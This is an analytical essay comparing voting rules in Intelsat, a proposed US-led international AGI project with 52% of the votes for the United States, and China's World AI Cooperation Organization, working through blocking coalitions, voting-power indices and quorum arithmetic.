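The 60-day rule covered only an experimental phase and the basic global network planned for 1967. Within those phases it applied to the choice of satellite type, which the US government cared about most because it would determine whether the network could serve poor countries cheaply. Europe could hold out for longer on user charges, the terms for new members and Comsat's fee, where the requirement stayed at 12.5 points.

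New members gradually weakened that position. Once they held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Japan and Australia in giving the United States the full 12.5 points it needed, and Europe could no longer block anything alone. If new members reached the 17% cap and sided with the United States, all eighteen other founders combined could not have stopped a decision. Canada, Japan and Australia lost leverage too, because their combined share fell below 8.5% as soon as the first new member joined. A founder negotiating for a blocking minority therefore has to work out whether that minority will still be able to block decisions after more members join.

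These sums show what members could do if they forced a vote, although the committee took most of its decisions unanimously. The other members could never adopt a proposal that the United States opposed.

### Comsat as member and manager

Each government could join Intelsat's commercial agreement itself or name a telecommunications body to do so. Britain named its Postmaster General, and the United States named Comsat, so a private company cast the American votes. Communications companies owned half of Comsat's shares and the public owned the rest. Each group elected six of Comsat's fifteen directors, and the US President appointed the other three, as Doyle describes.

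Comsat also managed the whole system for Intelsat. It drafted the yearly budgets, recommended which satellites to build, evaluated the bids and signed the contracts in its own name. The committee set general policy and had to approve any contract above $500,000, but by then Comsat had usually written the proposal. When Comsat recommended a supplier, its representative could cast 61% of the committee's votes for that recommendation.

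The other members had some protection against Comsat because they could inspect its accounts, demand the information they needed to do their job, and withhold the votes needed to approve its management fee. But they had no comparable staff of their own, and no measure of voting power includes the power to prepare decisions.

The US government also took an interest in how Comsat voted. A paper released by the National Archives discusses what instructions to give the company on a European proposal for regional satellites. In recollections published by COMSAT History, Abbott Washburn described Intelsat in its first six years as "very much a creature of the United States".

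### The settlement of 1973

The promised conference opened in Washington in February 1969, and the final text followed in May 1971. Of Intelsat's 79 members at the time, 73 voted for the new agreement, none voted against and four abstained, according to the American Presidency Project. The agreement came into force in February 1973.

American officials had expected to make concessions. The US government's *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of briefing papers from November 1968, concluded that the other members would not accept a permanent US veto. The United States had proposed capping each member's share of the votes at 50% and requiring a two-thirds majority for important decisions. The European governments wanted a rule that would prevent any one, two or three large members from blocking or imposing a decision.

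The European demand shaped the voting rules of the new Board of Governors, set out in the treaty text published by the United Nations (1981). Votes on the board still depended on use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. The other governors shared any excess equally. If American use had come to 50% on a board of 21, each of the other 20 governors would have gained half a percentage point. That would have doubled the vote of a governor whose countries held only 0.5%.

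The board could pass an important decision with the support of either at least four governors who held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block a proposal under the first rule, since the others had only 60%, but under the second it needed three other governors to vote with it. On a board of 22, the remaining 19 could overrule the United States and two allies.

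The American negotiators preferred to keep their full voting weight and prohibit only vetoes by one or two members. They reasoned in the briefing papers that the United States could almost always find two other members unwilling to overrule it. They ended up with a lower voting share and a ban that also covered vetoes by three members.

Other members could now block a decision too, if they had four governors and more than a third of the votes. Small countries gained seats as well as votes. Five or more countries from the same region could share a governor, however little they used the satellites, though there could be no more than five such governors. When governors were counted, each of these had the same weight as the American governor.

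The agreement created two further bodies, in which every member had one vote and important decisions needed two thirds of the votes. The Assembly of Parties, made up of governments, considered general policy, amendments and the appointment of the chief executive. The Meeting of Signatories, made up of the telecommunications bodies, set general rules on matters such as charges. The treaty gives each signatory one vote in the Meeting, although Forethought describes voting there as weighted.

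The United States gave up relatively little by accepting equal voting in the assembly, because the Board of Governors kept control of satellites, budgets and contracts. In 1968, US officials had planned to give the assembly whatever would raise its prestige while leaving the main decisions to the board. They also thought that an assembly with little real power would have to give every country one vote.

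Comsat lost its management role more slowly. It continued to provide technical and operational services under a six-year contract, directed by the board, until early 1979. A chief executive answerable to the board then took over. In 1968 American officials had considered trading their veto for a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for some years, and the outcome resembled that bargain.

### Why the allies' position improved

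European governments accepted weak terms in 1964 partly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The US government cared most about a quick start and the early technical choices. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, so by the time the permanent talks began, the United States already had much of what it wanted from its majority.

European technology alone does not explain the improvement. France and West Germany had no communications satellite until 1974, when an American rocket launched their first. Europe's own launcher, Ariane, first flew in 1979, eight years after the members agreed the new terms.

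The promise of a conference probably did more. US officials preparing for it dropped the idea of weighted votes because their partners would have taken this as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat. They suggested one vote per government and a two-thirds majority. The United States, which had 61% of the votes in 1964, therefore went into the renegotiation with one vote among more than sixty. It could still have refused to sign, but it would have given up the international support that had been a large part of its reason for founding Intelsat.

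European governments could also threaten to put some of their traffic on regional satellites. Another paper from the National Archives shows that American officials saw any regional system outside Intelsat as a danger to the whole organisation. The threat was limited while Europe depended on American rockets, and from 1965 the US government refused to launch communications satellites that were not part of Intelsat. By the end of 1970, however, it was seeking European partners for its space programme after the moon landings. Johnson (1971) reports in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that Comsat worried the government might offer these partners launches for regional satellites.

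Forethought, which proposes Intelsat as a model for building AGI jointly, argues that the interim rules left the United States in charge while giving its allies meaningful influence. Good evidence supports this. The allies had a say over charges and Comsat's fee, they could delay large contracts, and within nine years they removed both the American majority and the veto.

The opposing view is that Europe accepted the terms it was offered because it could not build a rival system. The interim voting rules support this view, since the 60-day rule let the United States proceed on the first satellites with the support of three non-European allies. Europe did have a small influence on matters outside that rule, but this depended on Europe staying united as the membership grew.

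Much of what the allies eventually gained came through the renegotiation clause, but that clause set no firm end date for the interim rules. The 1964 agreement named January 1970 as the target for a permanent arrangement but kept the interim rules in force until a new agreement replaced them, which happened three years after the target. If the talks had collapsed, the American majority would have continued indefinitely. A government joining an American-led AI body on similar terms would be safer with a fixed date on which the founding votes expire.

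## A joint AI project with 52% of votes for the US

Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for building AGI in March 2025 but did not specify how many votes each country should have. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes vote shares, with the United States holding 52%. The United States could decide ordinary business alone, as it could in Intelsat, but would need its allies' consent for a list of major decisions.

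### The proposal

MacAskill wants a joint AI project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, so that its members could slow down or pause without a rival overtaking them. He also wants the project to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A project run by the US government alone would put few limits on American power. One led by the UN would be more legitimate, but he considers it less feasible.

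He therefore limits what the allies decide. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the proposal and its companion papers, argues that giving other countries a real say in a fairly small number of decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project. The United States would run everything else, which should make the project easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. MacAskill also expects the United States to dominate AI under the most likely alternatives, so in his view an ally that accepts a small vote is not giving up a larger one elsewhere.

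He calls all this a tentative best guess, "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and does not plan to research it further. He has also grown more hesitant since writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

Votes in the project would follow equity, meaning shares of ownership.

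| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members, together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

The eight other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. Countries in good standing would receive their 10% free, and the other holders would have to cover that cost. Countries need not join the project to be in good standing, but they must stay within its limits on AI training and not attack its members. If the project spent $1 trillion, which MacAskill expects the largest single training run to cost by the end of the decade, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the eight other founders $167 billion between them,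 and later buyers the rest.

Half of the free 10% of equity would be split equally among qualifying countries and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity and a country of ten million people about 0.03%. Neither would get a seat on the board of governors, which requires more than 1% of the investment. The eight founders would share 15%, an average of just under 1.9% each. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would not get a seat either.

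Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need both two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members. Major decisions include choosing the company that develops the AI, choosing the values it is trained to follow, deciding when to deploy a model and amending the treaty.

### Why several governments

The case for sharing control at all comes mainly from a companion paper by Forethought. If AI rapidly improved itself, the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to act as a world government. *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that such a project should belong to a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes. The weights should be fixed because population could grow very fast after AGI, especially if digital minds counted as citizens, and under one person, one vote, a country could take over by increasing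 its own population.

Forethought sees little gain in going from a coalition to a global democracy. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

By the same arithmetic, the allies seem almost unnecessary, because adding the eight other founders to the United States raises the population from about 340 million to roughly 760 million, which is less than a tenfold increase. The allies matter much more for another reason given in the paper, which is that if one government becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. But they can do so inside the project only if the voting rules let them stop the United States.

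### Ordinary decisions

With 52% of the equity, the United States would always have more than half of the votes on ordinary decisions, so no other member's vote could change the result. On either index, the United States would have 100% of the voting power and every other member would have none, including eight allies that had paid $167 billion. Luxembourg also had a vote but no voting power in the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958.

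Any decision not on the list of major ones is ordinary, including some very important ones. Members would promise not to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved and could check that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. Neither that approval nor a change in the limit is on the list. With 52% of votes, the United States could decide alone whether to let a Japanese company train a larger model, and could approve an American company's request in the same way. The budget, the timing of training runs and the price of access are not on the list either. By contrast, Intelsat's 1964 rules required allied votes for both budgets and user charges.

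For ordinary business, the result is close to what *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts for any American-led project with allies. The paper concludes that consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by contributions each risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. It argues that the US government is more likely to make the decisions itself and notify or consult its allies. The allies would bargain over terms before joining, object afterwards and withdraw if they were unhappy enough. The paper compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which each partner's level of access depended partly on what it paid.

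Giving the US 52% of the votes, as MacAskill proposes, would resolve half of that objection, because a member with a majority cannot be outvoted. It would also limit any deadlock to major decisions. Compared with the other plan, an ally would therefore gain a formal vote that could not change the outcome of ordinary decisions, plus whatever power the rules for major decisions gave it.

### How 52% can become two-thirds

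Two-thirds looks out of reach for a member with 52%. But 52% is the US share of the equity, and part of the equity carries no votes. Companies and individuals may buy shares but not vote with them, and nobody votes with shares that are still unsold. If V is the percentage of equity that does carry votes, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever

52 / V ≥ 2/3, that is, whenever V ≤ 78.

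It is unclear whether the 10% held by countries in good standing counts towards V. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix makes votes proportional to equity, which suggests it does. But he lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, which suggests non-members' shares would carry no votes.

| Who can vote | Equity with votes | US share of the votes | Further equity the US needs for two-thirds |
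|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67% | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77% | 67.5% | None |
| Founders, and countries that have bought the whole 23% | 90% | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All of these | 100% | 52% | 14.7 points |

When the project opened, before anyone had bought shares, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes, whether or not countries in good standing could vote. If they could not, it would keep that share until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale, and would keep it indefinitely if companies bought 12 of those points first. An American technology company that invested in the project would therefore protect its government's voting position without the government spending anything.

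The eight other founders could never block a decision with their votes alone. They would need more than a third of the votes and would have only 22.4% even at the start. Sales to other countries would not necessarily help them. Once countries had bought all 23 points, the United States would need 8 points from other members, but it could get all 8 from the new buyers.

### What the founders' consent adds

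The founders' protection therefore depends on the separate requirement that two-thirds of them agree. Six of the nine founders must agree, so the United States needs the support of five of the other eight. Any four of those eight can block a decision together.

MacAskill includes this requirement in his summary and in his detailed table, where he relies on it to put "meaningful constraints on US power". His draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. The omission looks like an oversight in a document he describes as unfinished, but it completely changes who has power. The table gives the Banzhaf index for major decisions while the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes.

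| Member | With the founders' consent | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.9% | 100% |
| Each of the eight other founders | 9.4% | 0% |
| Any other member | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the version with consent come from counting the winning coalitions, which contain the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. There are 56 ways to choose five of the eight, 28 to choose six, 8 to choose seven and 1 to choose all eight, which makes 93 coalitions. The United States is critical to all of them. Any other founder, such as Britain, is critical only when exactly four of the remaining seven also agree, which can happen in 35 ways. Adding the 93 cases for the United States to 35 for each of the eight others gives 373, so the United States has a share of 93/373 and each other founder has 35/373.

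These figures greatly overstate the eight allies' power by putting it at three-quarters of the total. No coalition can win without the United States, so the allies' only power is to withhold agreement from something the United States wants. Coleman's two measures reflect this better. An allied founder scores 38% for preventing action and 8% for initiating it, against 100% and 22% for the United States, and the 8% counts only proposals that the United States supports. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the United States 44% and each ally 7%.

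Still, the right of any four of the eight allies to block a proposal is worth having. If the United States backs a proposal and each ally decides independently, with a 50% chance of voting yes, any given ally's vote settles the outcome 27% of the time. Each ally's consent counts equally, so New Zealand has as much say as Japan under this requirement. This benefits small founders, but it also lets the United States seek out the five allies that are easiest to persuade.

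Two groups of founders could each block a major decision if its four members voted together. One is Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States. The other is the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their role in making AI chips. The United States would therefore need the support of at least one country from each group to pass a major decision. The three European founders would be one vote short of a block, so they would need a partner from outside Europe.

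Countries that joined later would fare much worse. Suppose these later members had bought all 23 points, countries in good standing had no votes, and the eight founders held equal shares. Five founders would then bring 9.4 points, more than the 8 the United States needed. Whenever enough founders agreed, the United States would already have the votes it needed, and the later members' votes could not change any decision, ordinary or major. If the founders' shares were unequal and only the smaller ones agreed, the United States might need a few points from the later members.

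MacAskill encourages China to join, but his plan gives only the United States a veto. Even if China bought everything on sale, it would hold 25.6% of the votes, less than the third it would need to block a major decision by itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains why a major power would probably refuse such terms. The paper discusses who should approve rules built into AI chips, and argues that a major state without enough votes to block new rules would be exposed to collusion, because the others could adopt rules that slowed down the chips or models it mainly used. It therefore expects major states to demand something close to a veto, though it notes that the power to overrule a single state could also guard against too much concentration of power.

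### What happens when a decision fails

What the founders can achieve by blocking varies a good deal across the nine kinds of major decision in the draft treaty.

| Major decision | Result if it does not pass |
|---|---|
| Choosing the company that develops AGI | No company gets the contract |
| Constraining the values the AI is trained to follow | The AI has no agreed constraints |
| Deploying a model | The model stays undeployed |
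| Passing intellectual property to a company | The project keeps it |
| Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up | The weights stay secret |
| Excluding a country or company willing to accept the rules | The applicant joins |
| Deciding whether a non-member is in good standing | Not specified |
| Amending the treaty | The treaty stays as it is |
| Enforcing the project's agreements | Nobody enforces them |

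Four worried allies could block decisions on deployment, intellectual property and the release of weights, where inaction is the cautious outcome. They could also delay the choice of a company, which would give them a strong bargaining position at the start, when nothing can happen without a contract. The admission rules also favour them, because the United States would have to persuade five of the eight if it wanted to keep China out, although later buyers would gain little once inside.

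The rule on deployment might protect the allies less than it appears to, because MacAskill does not define deployment. The most consequential use of a very capable model could be inside the project, for research on better AI. If deployment meant only release to customers, the United States could direct that research with its simple majority.

Two of the defaults favour the United States. The draft treaty makes "constraints" on the AI's values a major decision, such as constraints that prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. An American government that wanted a loyal AI would only have to withhold its votes, because the other members could not adopt the constraint alone. MacAskill's earlier table instead describes the item as the choice of the AI's "alignment targets". Under that wording, the United States would need consent for any values it proposed, and four allies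 could refuse a model loyal to Washington.

The other members would also need US votes to enforce the agreement against the United States. MacAskill therefore relies on technical safeguards against a US breach, such as kill switches in the data centres and model weights split among the founders.

### Critics and replies

MacAskill concedes that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI. Forethought adds that pressing for a global democracy could lead the United States to go ahead alone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part in such a project. The survey is weak support for excluding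 anyone, because how people would like their own country run is little evidence of how their governments would vote on releasing an AI model.

People at Forethought disagree about whether to centralise AI development at all. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that doing so is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. MacAskill lists the same worry among his main hesitations. He answers that several governments can restrain one another, but this again depends on the founders' consent. Without it, the plan would merge the leading AI efforts into one organisation, ban the members' rival projects and leave a single government in charge.

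Others doubt that the companies and governments now leading in AI would agree. The table in *Open global investment comparisons and critique* rates their likely openness to an Intelsat for AGI as low and lists its set-up time as years. It gives better ratings to open global investment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that private companies develop AGI under government rules and that anyone in the world, including foreign governments, may buy shares. The table rates this proposal as more likely to be accepted, with a set-up time of months and a lower concentration of power. Some of these ratings are Bostrom's opinions and the rest are the compilers'. The table also assumes that the participating governments would jointly control an Intelsat for AGI, an assumption that does not fit a project in which one government has 52% of the votes.

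A joint project may take years to set up, but that may not rule it out, since Intelsat took two. Bostrom's plan is probably easier to adopt, but it offers other governments less control. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) sketches a version in which a single American company could issue some shares with one vote and others with ten. According to the comparison table, the host government and the heads of the laboratories would hold control. A foreign government would have a claim on the profits but could not stop a deployment, whereas four allied founders in MacAskill's project could.

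It is also uncertain whether allies would accept weighted votes. Forethought's survey of voting rules tentatively concludes that Western allies would, because most of the opposition to weighted voting has come from developing countries. It notes that this could be wrong, since states may tolerate weighted votes only in lending institutions, or only where members pay in large sums. A joint AI project would probably meet the second condition. The survey also associates weighted voting with lower compliance. Compliance matters more here than in a development bank, because MacAskill asks members to give up training their own frontier models.

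A reader of the Intelsat study raised a different objection, that a project with many members could not keep its technology from spreading. Forethought replied that some spread might be good because it would reduce the concentration of power. It added that a small membership and strict security would limit further spread, and that countries inside the project would have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves. The reply is reasonable, but it conflicts with the case for broad participation, since each new member makes the project more representative but also makes its secrets harder to keep.

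### Changes to the draft that would matter most

The most important change would be to write the requirement for the founders' consent into the treaty itself. The present draft treats amendments as a major decision, so if the United States held two-thirds of the votes, it could rewrite the treaty alone, including the list of major decisions meant to constrain it. An ally would also want the treaty to state who decides whether a question is major. If that were an ordinary decision, the United States could reclassify any question it liked.

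Changing how the project counts two-thirds would help less. If the threshold were two-thirds of all equity, including shares without votes, the United States could never reach it alone. But at the start only 67% of the equity would carry votes, just above the 66.7% required, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block every major decision. The United States would be unlikely to accept that. Intelsat's 1964 rule, which required 12.5 points beyond the largest member's own vote, would work better. If the eight founders held equal shares, each would start with 2.8% of the votes, and the United States would need five of them, the same number as under the founders' consent. But this rule would protect the founders less well as the project grew, because the United States could get the 12.5 points from countries that had bought shares.

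Moving a few items onto the list, most obviously approval of members' own training runs and changes to the computing limit, would make a large difference and require little drafting. The treaty should also require consent for the AI's values as a whole, as in MacAskill's table, and not only for constraints on them.

All of these changes strengthen the power to block, but the allies still could not get anything adopted that the United States opposed. They could come closer if permission to deploy a model expired after, say, six months and had to be renewed under the same rule. Four founders could then end a deployment that had turned out to be dangerous by refusing to renew it, whereas under the draft they can only stop it from starting. The United States would resist expiring approvals because companies and government departments would come to depend on the model.

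An expiry date matters most for the voting shares. MacAskill's arrangement is interim, with permanent rules to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. This is firmer than Intelsat's target of 1970, but the draft has no provision for what happens if the members fail to agree by then. The American lead in AI may also grow, and Forethought warns that the United States might then be less willing to trade away later influence. Five years is a long time to wait if AGI quickly gives its owner overwhelming power. An ally would do better with a date tied to an earlier milestone and an automatic fallback, such as the 40% cap on any one member's votes that Intelsat adopted in 1973.

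## One vote for every state

Giving every state one vote, whatever its wealth, population or computing power, is the opposite of MacAskill's plan for a joint AI project, which would give most countries a small free stake and no seat on the board. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, and so will the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

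### Why countries without AI laboratories want an equal vote

The oldest argument for equal votes is legal. The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of its members, which means that no state has authority over another and a larger economy does not give a state more rights. In December 1974 developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to apply this principle to economic institutions. The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the Assembly adopted by 120 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions, declares that "all States are juridically equal" and have a right to take part fully in decisions on the world's economic problems. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it, and the IMF kept weighted voting.

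Equal votes can also be defended without appealing to sovereignty. Countries that build no advanced AI will still have to live with its effects on jobs, security and public debate, and they will depend on systems that foreign companies can change or withdraw. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

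A UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly developing countries, took part in none (United Nations, *治理人工智能，助力造福人类*, 2024; in English, *Governing AI for Humanity*). Camelli and de Mooij therefore argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the UN must take the lead.

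Equal votes also have practical advantages. Members do not have to agree on a formula for dividing votes, and the shares cannot go out of date as the IMF's have. A regulator needs the cooperation even of states that would have almost no votes under a weighted system. A country with no say over limits on AI training would have less reason to turn away a company that wanted to build a data centre there to escape those limits.

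The argument from effects is a weaker case for equal votes than it first appears, because it supports giving a say to the people AI affects, and states' populations vary widely. Indonesia and Dominica have both signed the WAICO agreement, but Indonesia has about four thousand times as many inhabitants and would get many more votes if only the number of people affected mattered. In the General Assembly, the 129 smallest members could supply the two-thirds majority required for important questions, yet less than a tenth of the world's people live in them.

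Equal votes are easier to defend as protection for small states. Dominica, with around 70,000 people, would have almost no voting power if votes were weighted by population, income or computing power, and it has few other ways to influence larger states.

### What equal votes can achieve in the General Assembly

Most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and its work on AI follows this pattern. In August 2025 the Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by a large majority, despite strong objections from the United States (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). No state could veto either decision, but the panel gives advice and the Dialogue is a place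 to talk, so neither can require a government or company to do anything.

The Assembly can also start negotiations on a treaty, but the treaty binds only the states that join it. The Assembly called the negotiations that led to a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. That treaty has been in force since 2021, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined. A majority could produce a treaty on advanced AI in the same way, over American and Chinese objections, but it would bind only countries with little advanced AI.

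The Assembly does make binding decisions about the UN's own budget, and equal voting on those decisions has come under pressure. In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut the American contribution from 25% of the budget to 20% until the UN gave members budget votes in proportion to what they paid. The Assembly kept equal votes, so developing countries could still outvote the United States on the budget, but they could not make Congress pay. In 1986 the Assembly agreed that a smaller committee should first try to settle the size of the budget by consensus, which gave the large contributors much of the protection they wanted.

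### Equal votes at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that states can also run an expensive project with equal votes. Twelve states signed its Convention in 1953, and it had 25 members in 2025. Each member has one vote in the Council, which decides most questions by simple majority and adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of members voting. Contributions depend on national income, with Germany paying about a fifth of the total and several members paying less than 1%. A member that votes against the budget still owes its share.

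If all 25 of CERN's member states vote, 17 can adopt a budget. In principle, these could be the 17 that pay least, which together supply less than a quarter of contributions. In practice, though, the large contributors have something close to a collective veto over money. Member states review spending in a Finance Committee before it reaches the Council, and papers put to that committee typically require the support of states that pay at least 51% of all contributions. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay more than half, so the four of them could hold up a proposal in the committee, but none could do so alone.

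CERN's members also have less to fear from losing a vote than the members of an AI project would. They want much the same thing from CERN, and Posner and Sykes expect states to accept lower voting thresholds when that is the case. The Convention rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to make its results generally available, so a majority cannot use the laboratory to gain an advantage over the minority. A joint project to build AGI would have to keep its most important results secret, and control over their use could bring military power. CERN is a better precedent for a shared laboratory that studies AI safety and publishes its findings.

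### The agreement signed in Shanghai

WAICO has open membership, like the General Assembly, but a narrower mandate. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, gives the best public account of its terms, going through the founding agreement article by article.

WAICO's purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it, and address risks together. The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. Its functions include providing training, supporting open-source AI, matching members' needs with suppliers, and coordinating members' strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually adopt legally binding principles without a further treaty, but none of the functions he lists would let it inspect a laboratory or limit model training.

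WAICO will have a Secretariat and a Council, where all members sit and take decisions. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and decides by consensus. If members have exhausted every effort to reach consensus, they can adopt a decision by two-thirds of those present and voting. The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, so the rules of procedure will probably determine who judges whether consensus has failed. That matters because members may never reach a vote, as at the World Trade Organization, where members have a right to vote but hardly ever use it.

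The Council sets each member's yearly contribution on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, and it may also consider a country's level of development and capacity to pay. The postal union has ten classes and a special class for the least developed countries. Members in the top class pay a hundred times as much as those in the special class. A larger payment brings no extra votes in WAICO, unlike in the International Institute of Agriculture.

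WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. It can earn revenue from joint projects too. A member can leave with at least a year's notice, but must first settle what it owes.

### How many votes it takes

The first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan also signed, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica followed at the end of July. By November there were 38 founding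 members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The table shows what the two-thirds rules require at different sizes, assuming that everyone who attends votes yes or no.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if all attend | Votes to block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
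| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would carry a decision in an organisation of 29. But if 20 members vote, 13 is only 65%, just short of two-thirds, so 14 are needed. He also warns that a single vote in favour could be enough in an organisation of three. That is wrong if both members of a two-member quorum vote, because one vote is only half.

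Both of his figures become possible if one member abstains. Treaties often leave abstentions out of the count. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, for example, defines members present and voting as those that vote yes or no. If WAICO does the same, 13 votes out of 19 would be enough, and so would one vote out of one. In an organisation of 38, if half of a 26-member quorum abstained, nine votes could pass a decision. A member that dislikes a proposal should therefore vote against it, since abstaining lowers the number of yes votes it needs.

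However, 13 of the 38 members can stop the Council from deciding anything by staying away, because the remaining 25 are one short of a quorum. They can also block a decision by attending and voting no. In Intelsat, by contrast, a European boycott would have failed.

The African members could form such a group by themselves. The ten original signatories with Togo, Sudan and Tanzania make 13, so one defection would end the block. Even so, no African government had comparable power in any of the weighted systems considered so far. China needs 12 partners to stop a decision that all the other members support. If it finds only 11, the remaining 26 members can overrule it. In MacAskill's project, no combination of members could overrule the United States.

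WAICO's voting rule still makes it much easier to block a decision than to pass one. On Coleman's measures, if all 38 members vote, each scores 40% for preventing action and less than 1% for initiating it. These figures assume that each member votes yes or no at random, with equal probability, whereas members that have tried for months to reach consensus will usually agree more than that. Even so, a small state that wanted WAICO to do something new would need the votes of 25 other members.

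### The first three members

All these figures depend on how many states ratify, because a signature alone gives no vote. The agreement comes into force after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). One more state could therefore establish WAICO.

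In an organisation of three, any two members can hold a meeting and adopt a decision against the wishes of the third. Magliveras worries that this would turn WAICO into an arrangement between two countries. WAICO may have only three members for a short time, but the Council will have to settle matters in that time including its rules of procedure, its financial regulations, the scale of contributions and any applications from states that have not signed. China and Russia could decide all of these together. If the same voting rule applied to later changes, a full Council of 38 would need 26 votes to reverse decisions made by two members.

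Signatories that care about the rules have a strong reason to ratify early. If WAICO had ten members, China and Russia would need the support of at least three others even at a poorly attended meeting. The founders could also have avoided the problem by requiring, say, 15 ratifications, though WAICO would then have taken longer to start.

### China's influence beyond its vote

China will have one vote in 38, or 2.6%, but it will have other kinds of influence. It proposed the organisation, and the Secretariat will be based in Shanghai. Russia's foreign ministry has to notify the Chinese government of Russia's acceptance, so China also handles the formalities of joining. If Chinese officials filled the Secretariat's senior posts, China could also prepare decisions, as Comsat did in Intelsat, and the other members would need their own staff to check the proposals.

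China is also likely to pay for much of what members want. Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also announced cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. If China pays for these programmes directly, the Council does not have to vote on them, and China can decide which countries benefit.

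The favourable reading is that China is offering poorer countries things that existing AI bodies do not. CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as China's answer to calls from developing countries for help in closing the digital and AI divide. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said he appreciated China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026) links membership to the country's plans for AI.

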